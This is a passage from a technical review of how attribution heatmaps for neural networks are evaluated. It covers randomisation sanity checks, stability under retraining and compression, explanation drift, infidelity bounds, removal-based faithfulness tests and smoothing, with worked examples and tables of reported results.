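A faithful heatmap should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no upper layer can, so the pixel should have almost no relevance whether the upper weights are learned or random. Binder and colleagues kept the learned weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12, randomised the rest with five seeds and computed LRP heatmaps. The outlines of a fish and a golf ball remained visible, while the surface of a lake and the grass remained irrelevant.

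Large activations tend to stay important too. Suppose every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in another, and a neuron above them receives random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the large activations contribute a positive total, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most

$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

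where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of large and small activations. Each total is a normally distributed random number whose spread depends on the squared activations, and the ratio of two such numbers follows a known distribution, the Cauchy distribution. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, the probability is about 3%. If the small activations are nine times as numerous, it is about 9%. The theorem covers a single neuron. Binder and colleagues also estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them to be low.

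Skip connections preserve part of the output itself. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last stage of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed strongly correlated with their previous values, and the LRP heatmap barely changed. Around a given input, one can approximate such a network as

$$f(x) \approx A(x;\theta) + B(x)$$

where only $A$ depends on the randomised weights θ. A method that explains a sum by adding the explanations of its parts will keep the heatmap of $B$, and it is right to do so.

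The skip-connection argument applies best when one layer is random and the layers above it are intact. But Adebayo and colleagues randomised the output layer first, and no skip connection can preserve a class score once the weights that compute it are random. Intact lower layers also can't explain why guided backpropagation gave the same pictures when every layer was random. Part of the reason may be that random convolutions also respond to edges. Adebayo and colleagues show that in a network with a single convolution, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neurons around it are active, and that pattern differs at an edge. Guided backpropagation also discards negative values, much as the positive-only rule does, and rank collapse may leave it with little sensitivity to the upper layers.

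Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should respond to the model's parameters. They advise using the test only to check whether a heatmap responds at all, not to rank methods whose heatmaps do respond.

### Later versions of the test

The choice of images also affects whether a method passes the test. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce a heatmap of that object. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) combined several objects in each image and let only one of them determine the label. The trained networks' heatmaps then highlighted that object and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

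In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the advantage that noisy heatmaps have in this test. Their smooth version of the test averages heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom up. The similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose, which is a worse result, while those of guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP barely changed. But the largest difference between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the differences, or 50 copies are too few to remove it.

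Their efficient version randomises the whole network and does not compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each heatmap into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat R) - \xi(R)}{\xi(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the original heatmap and $\hat R$ is the one from the random network. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to give a less informative heatmap, so a good method should score above zero. However, a histogram does not record where the relevance values are in the image. If randomising the network moved all the relevance from a dog to the sky without changing the values, the method would score zero even though the heatmap had clearly changed.

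Researchers still use the original test alongside these repairs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs it from the top down with unsigned rank correlations, the combination that the criticism affects most. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the efficient version on satellite and aerial images. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, cites the criticism but still lists the test as a measure of fidelity.

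*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a test that shuffled the weights of one layer at a time. The rank correlation with the original heatmap was about 0.1 for three layers and 0.92 for the fourth. The method may have ignored the fourth layer, or that layer may have had little effect on the output. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how much the output changed, as well as the correlations.

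Few people dispute that a heatmap that never changes in this test is useless for studying what the model learned, or that one that does change may still be wrong. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) make the second point in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They also recommend repeating the test with several random draws, in case two heatmaps are similar by accident.

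### Fine-tuning, retraining and compression

In practice, people retrain, fine-tune or compress a model and hope that its predictions stay as good as before. But even models with nearly identical outputs can be made to give different heatmaps, because the data do not determine the gradient in directions along which the data never vary.

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (July 2026), Elangovan and Ting compared heatmaps from two stages of training. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes. For the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), they trained only the final layer, then they fine-tuned the whole network. They compared heatmaps from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19 on 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

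The two attribution methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, are related to Grad-CAM. Elangovan and Ting scaled each heatmap to the range from 0 to 1 and marked the area above 0.2. The overlap is the area marked at both stages divided by the area marked at at least one. They also computed the ordinary correlation between the two heatmaps.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
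|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, the most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and method. They want anyone who claims stability to name the method, and makers of medical devices to specify it when they apply for approval.

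That advice is sensible, but the reversal is less clear than the averages suggest. The averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis counts for over half of each figure although it makes up only 4% of the test images. InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is 0.078 with these weights, but the paper also gives it as 0.019, which matches an unweighted average. The order of InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 reverses in only one class, pneumonia. In each of the other four classes, the same network leads under both methods, and ResNet50V2 is last in all five.

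Ranking the models by correlation gives a different order, with ResNet50V2 first under both methods. One reason may be that overlap depends on how much of the image the marked areas cover. Two unrelated areas that each cover a share $q$ of the image have an overlap of about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.33 if each covers half the image and 0.82 if each covers 90%. InceptionV3's LayerCAM heatmaps may have a high overlap despite their low correlation because they cover much of the image.

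The functions the networks compute also changed by different amounts. Between the two epochs, InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.77 to 0.97, while DenseNet201's stayed at about 0.94. Using only correctly classified images excludes changes in the predicted class, but a network may still have reached the same class in a new way, and a changed heatmap may correctly reflect that.

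Elangovan and Ting report no repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much these networks' heatmaps would overlap between two runs that differ only in their random seed, or whether the differences between architectures would recur with retraining. For other architectures, they cite a 2021 medical imaging study by Arun and colleagues, in which heatmaps from different networks agreed poorly.

Compression often rounds a model's weights, which can change the output more than the heatmap as long as the same neurons stay active. In the two-layer network with weights of 10 and −9, changing every −9 to −9.09 lowers the output at (1, 1) from 1 to 0.83, a drop of 17%. The gradient × input scores change by only about 1%, from 181 and −180 to 182.6 and −181.8. The output changes more because it is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers are large relative to it.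 If rounding switches a neuron on or off, however, the heatmap can jump, as it does when an input crosses a border between linear regions. This is a toy network, and large compressed models may behave differently.

### Explanation drift in continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks and keeps only a few examples from the earlier ones. Forgetting usually shows up as lower accuracy on old tasks. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, October 2026) examines a less visible form called explanation drift. The network still classifies old images correctly, but its heatmaps shift from useful features, such as a bird's beak, to incidental ones, such as the leaves behind it.

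Earlier remedies store a heatmap with each saved image and penalise the network if later heatmaps differ from it. If the network already relied on the leaves when the heatmap was stored, the penalty reinforces that mistake in every later task. The heatmaps then look stable because training has kept the network relying on the wrong features.

Elisha and colleagues use a language model to list visual features for each class and a segmentation model to find them in the saved images. This gives them target regions that don't depend on the network's own heatmaps. Training rewards relevance in those regions, with relevance computed by LRP-ε for convolutional networks and AttnLRP for transformers. A penalty also keeps the pattern of the background relevance steady but lets its size shrink.

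Elisha and colleagues expect relevance on the chosen features to crowd out relevance on the background, because the relevance scores must add up to roughly the logit. Signed scores weaken this argument, since large positive and negative scores on the background can cancel. They acknowledge that relevance is signed and treat crowding out as a hypothesis to test.

On photographs of 200 bird species, split into ten tasks, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for an older method that stores Grad-CAM heatmaps. The older method reached only 73.3% when it stored LRP heatmaps instead, so the choice of attribution method explains little of the gain. When Grad-CAM was used for both methods, the average overlap between heatmaps and annotated regions rose from 52.6% to 58.8%.

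The overlap figures measure where the relevance ended up after the last task, not how far it moved between tasks. A heatmap can also cover the bird without being faithful, so accuracy gives more direct evidence of what the network relies on. On Fitzpatrick17K, a set of skin-disease photographs in which skin tone can act as a misleading cue, accuracy was 60.5% with the new method, 38.7% with the stored Grad-CAM heatmaps, and 58.1% with the better of two methods designed to remove such biases.

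## Does an unstable heatmap misreport the model?

Many researchers treat instability as evidence that a heatmap is unreliable. Sengupta and colleagues make stability under small input changes an axiom for reliable explanations, but they say their index complements measures of faithfulness rather than replaces them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones.

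The opposing view is that a faithful heatmap must vary wherever the model does. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a model can give two similar sentences the same label for different reasons. To show this, they built text classifiers in two parts. An extractor picks some of the words, and a classifier receives only those words, so the words behind a decision are known without an attribution method. For film reviews, the extractor picked 20% of the words. Ju and colleagues then searched for synonyms that would change its choice but keep the label. Replacing 10% of the words was enough to make the extractor pick entirely different words in 31.8% of the reviews, and replacing 20% was enough in 50.5%.

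These are worst cases from a deliberate search. A model that must either pick or drop each word also probably switches more abruptly than an ordinary network. The experiment shows that a changed heatmap can be correct, but not how often it is.

The same issue arises when the model changes. Suppose a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. One training run produces a model that uses only the Celsius column, and another produces a model that uses only the Fahrenheit column but makes the same predictions. A faithful ranking must put a different column first each time, so it cannot be stable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove more generally that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is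 to average the importance scores over about 25 retrained models, but the average describes the whole collection, not the one model in use.

### Checking the scores of the two-layer network

The two-layer network that reached the growth bound is small enough to check directly. The table compares its scores at (1, 1), where the output is 1, with the effects of changing the inputs.

| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
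|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 and gradient × input | 181 | −180 |
| Effect of a 1% increase, times 100 | 181 | −180 |
| Output with the feature minus output without it | 91 | −99 |
| Shapley value | 95.5 | −94.5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| Positive-only rule | 1 | 0 |

The steep slope is real, since raising $x_1$ by 1% lifts the output from 1 to 2.81. Removing one feature at a time, by setting it to zero, gives effects of 91 and −99. These add up to −8 rather than the output of 1, because each feature's effect depends on whether the other is present.

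Shapley values address this by averaging each feature's effect over all orders of adding the features. With both features at zero, the output is 0. Adding $x_1$ first raises it to 100, and adding $x_1$ second raises it from −90 to 1, so the average effect of $x_1$ is (100 + 91)/2 = 95.5. For $x_2$, the two effects are −90 and −99, which average −94.5. The two Shapley values add up to 1, the output with both features present. This calculation sets missing features to zero, which Sarpong and Commey list as one of three common choices.

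The large opposing scores are therefore mostly real, but propagation overstates the effect of removing a feature about twofold. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.1 × 181 + 0.9 × 81 = 91, because the slope drops from 181 to 81 once $x_1$ falls below 0.9. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives 181 and −180, because it shrinks both features together. So the scores are too large only as estimates of the effect of removing one feature while keeping the other. The positive-only map has a much larger error in the opposite direction, since it gives $x_2$ no relevance at all.

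The factor of two applies only to two layers. If the same hidden layer is repeated to make a 16-layer network, the relevances reach about 1.4 × 10²⁰ and the removal effects about 10¹⁶. Propagation then overstates the effects about 15,000-fold, although most of the growth is still real.

### What a jump in the scores gets wrong

At the border where the second hidden neuron switches off, the scores jump from 201.1 and −180 to 111.1 and −90. The removal effects are 111.1 and −90 on both sides. They cannot jump, because each is the difference between two outputs that change continuously. The scores are therefore wrong as estimates of the removal effects just below the border, but exact above it.

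Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, prove a general version of this. They measure the infidelity of a map Φ as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

where $I$ is a change to the input, such as the removal of some features, and Φ holds a score per unit of change. The first term is the effect that the map predicts, and the square bracket is the effect on the model. Let $A$ be the most that the predicted effect changes, on average over $I$, within some distance of $x$. Let $B(x)$ and $B(x - I)$ be the most that the output changes within the same distance of the original input and of the altered one. Then the infidelity somewhere within that distance is at least

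$$\left(\frac{A - B(x) - B(x - I)}{2}\right)^2$$

whenever the bracket is positive. At the border in the two-layer network, the predicted effect of removing $x_1$ changes by 90 while the true effect hardly changes, so at least one of the two predictions must be wrong by 45 or more.

This supports the first view, but only for changes $I$ that are large compared with the distance between the two inputs. For smaller changes, the output can vary as much as the prediction does, and the bound drops to zero. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change on either side of the border, so a map of slopes can be unstable and still faithful. An unstable map of removal effects can be faithful only if the model's output is just as unstable.

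*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, which introduced relative stability, also proposes comparing changes in a map with changes in the model's behaviour, including its internal activations. That is fairer than comparing them with changes in the input alone, but the jump here would still count as instability, because the output and both hidden activations change continuously at the border and only the slopes jump.

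### When the size of a score matters

Doubling every score changes neither the ranking of the features nor a picture scaled to its largest score. Yeh and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each map by the best-fitting constant before computing its infidelity. In the two-layer network, multiplying the LRP-0 scores by 0.53 gives about 95 and −95, each within 5 of the corresponding removal effect. Rescaling cannot correct the positive-only map, because its score for $x_2$ is zero.

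Uneven growth does change the ranking of features. Suppose the output also includes a term $120x_3$, with $x_3 = 1$. LRP-0 gives the three features scores of 181, −180 and 120, while their removal effects are 91, −99 and 120. The feature with the largest effect gets the smallest score in magnitude, because cancellation inflates only the other two scores.

Growth can also differ between inputs. At (1.2, 1), where the second hidden neuron is off, the score and removal effect of $x_1$ are both 120. At (1, 1), its score is 181 but its removal effect is 91. Someone comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that removing $x_1$ has a larger effect at (1, 1). The size of the scores therefore matters to anyone who compares patients, averages maps over a dataset or reads relevance in physical units such as degrees.

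### True and spurious sensitivity in a chaotic system

In most applications, nobody knows how sensitive a good model should be. The Lorenz-63 system, three equations that simplify the motion of a heated fluid, is an exception. Its state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. In the corridor between the lobes, a tiny change in the starting state can determine which lobe the system enters next.

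In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, from August 2026, Higgs and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to predict the state a quarter of a time unit ahead. The network explained 99.99% of the variance on test data. They also computed the true slopes from the equations, without using the network, and used them to build a reference for each family of methods. For gradients, the reference is the slopes themselves. For gradient × input and LRP, it is the slopes times the state, and for integrated gradients and Shapley values, it is the slopes averaged along a path from the mean state.

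Across 500 states, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the same family, excluding the positive-only rule, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched reference. Two methods can therefore produce very different scores even when each closely matches the reference for its own family. This helps explain why, in a result Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation between six methods' explanations of the same predictions was below 0.5.

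For most methods, agreement with the matching reference was best in the corridor, where the true system stretches small differences most unevenly. The network's forecasts were slightly better on the lobes, but its slopes were less accurate there. Higgs and colleagues reason that errors grow slowly on the lobes, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well. In the corridor, a heatmap that changes sharply between neighbouring states may reflect real physics, and a stability test would penalise it. Part of the pattern may come from their error measure, which depends on the angle between the network's slopes and the true ones. The same absolute error turns a small slope vector further than a large one.

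The comparison tests the network as much as the heatmap. A gradient map is by definition the network's slope, so where it departs from the physics, the network has learned the wrong slope and the map shows it correctly. Higgs and colleagues describe a larger example from 2026. Tian and colleagues computed the exact slopes of GraphCast, an AI weather model, and found that it overestimated the sensitivity to moisture about tenfold and responded spuriously at the location of the perturbation itself. For Cyclone Xynthia, by contrast, another AI weather model and a physics-based one both traced the storm's strengthening to the same narrow band of moisture.

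To find out whether a suspicious sensitivity comes from the model or from the heatmap, one has to change the input and check whether the model's output changes as the score predicts. Comparing the model's behavior with the physics then shows whether the model is right.

### What removal tests can decide

Faithfulness tests make this kind of check on real models, but the result depends on which changes the tester makes. Yeh and colleagues prove that the map with the lowest infidelity is the gradient when the changes are tiny steps in single features. It corresponds to occlusion scores when the tester removes one feature at a time, and to Shapley values for a particular mix of larger removals. In the two-layer network, gradient × input predicts the effects of 1% changes exactly, while the Shapley values predict only about half of each effect. For full removal of one feature, the Shapley values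 are off by 4.5 each, and gradient × input by 90 and 81. The positive-only map is off by 90 and 99, so without rescaling this test barely distinguishes a map that doubles both effects from one that omits them.

Ju and colleagues make the related objection that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so maps that resemble it score higher. They compared three methods on a film-review classifier. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over likely replacements for it, and HEDGE scores a group of words by replacing the rest with padding. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability under three versions of the test, where higher counts as better.

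| Method | Delete important words | Replace important words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the version closest to its own procedure, although Marg's lead is small. The same doubt applies to the blurred-patch occlusion test in which guided backpropagation beat gradient × input.

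Tests can also disagree when they remove features in the same way. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common criteria, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Sufficiency measures how much of the output is lost when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when they are removed. Take a model with the output $0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$ and all three features equal to 1. Keeping only $x_1$ loses 0.4 and keeping only $x_3$ loses 0.6, so sufficiency ranks $x_1$ higher. Removing $x_1$ loses nothing, because $x_2$ keeps the maximum at 1, while removing $x_3$ loses 0.4, so comprehensiveness ranks $x_3$ higher. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between such tests must depend on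 what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan may need a different test from an engineer looking for a bug.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen show the effect of the removal method on a medical model, a transformer that sorts breast-MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They tested seven heatmap methods by pixel-flipping whole patches, where a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. They removed patches by painting them black or white, filling them with the image's lowest value, or masking them inside the transformer so that they took no part in the calculation.

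| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest value | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, HiResCAM does slightly worse than a random order, and the best method beats random by only 0.009, compared with 0.176 for the best methods with masking. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to black and white values far outside the range of real scans. The top two methods also change order, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so this change is less certain than the loss of separation.

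They also averaged each method's maps over the three classes. This worsened Grad-CAM's score under masking from 0.336 to 0.475, which suggests that much of its lead comes from target sensitivity. The study used only 116 test scans and a model with 57% accuracy, and it did not include LRP or gradient × input. The paper also reports two scores for GMAR, 0.412 and 0.445, under what appears to be the same masking test.

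Masking patches is cleaner than painting over them, but a model may respond oddly to missing patches if it wasn't trained with them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes and training has prepared the model for those changes. Under these conditions, a removal test can show that a map beats a random order or predicts one kind of change better than another map does, but it can't show that a map is faithful in general.

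### Are more stable maps more faithful?

Yeh and colleagues measured both properties on the same maps, averaging over 50 images per dataset. They scaled every map to the same length before measuring its largest change under small perturbations, and rescaled it before computing infidelity, so differences in size do not explain the results. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | MNIST, change | MNIST, infidelity | CIFAR-10, change | CIFAR-10, infidelity | ImageNet, change | ImageNet, infidelity |
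|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Same, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 1.15 | 13.94 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 16.03 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Same, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.90 | 15.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Optimal for removed squares | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

SmoothGrad lowered infidelity in every case, but on ImageNet it did so only slightly, while roughly halving instability. The map with by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet was also the least stable. Yeh and colleagues designed that map for the kind of removal the test uses, which gave it an advantage, but the result still shows that a map can be very faithful by this measure without being stable.

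Their theory explains when smoothing helps. The infidelity of the smoothed map is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original maps nearby. $C_1$ is small if the model's true effects vary little over the smoothed region compared with the maps' errors, and $C_2$ is small if those errors have opposite signs and cancel. The bound needs $C_1$ to be below ¼. (The paper states a looser condition, under which the factor can be negative.) Over a wide region the true effects vary more, and the guarantee fails. On handwritten digits, infidelity first fell as the smoothing radius grew and then rose again, while the maps kept getting more stable. On the MNIST network of Maess and colleagues, pixel-flipping likewise preferred an intermediate γ.

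Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad can lose faithfulness as it gains robustness, and report supporting tests with six explanation methods. This is compatible with the gains from mild smoothing. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) stabilises a heatmap by taking roughly the median of the maps for noisy copies of the input. The stabilised maps scored better on faithfulness tests that allow for noise, but some unstabilised maps scored higher on the ordinary tests. The paper suggests that these higher-scoring maps pick up fragile features or artefacts. But if the model uses fragile features, a faithful map should show them.

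A smoother model avoids much of this conflict. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that a gradient is completely faithful only to a model without curvature, so training that reduces curvature can improve both stability and faithfulness. In Yeh and colleagues' tests on a digit network, adversarial training reduced the largest change in gradient × input from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. It also reduced the infidelity of SHAP, which uses no gradients, from 1.20 to 0.14. Some of the improvement may therefore occur because the network's output changes less when pixels are removed, which shrinks every method's errors.

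Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people could use the maps. They trained one model to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to tell from a heatmap which one a model used. Guessing would give 50%. People were right 47% of the time with gradient maps, 50% with the smoothed version and 88% with the map that minimised infidelity. Each percentage is based on 32 answers, so people got one more answer right with the smoothed maps than with the gradient maps, and 13 more with the maps that minimised infidelity.
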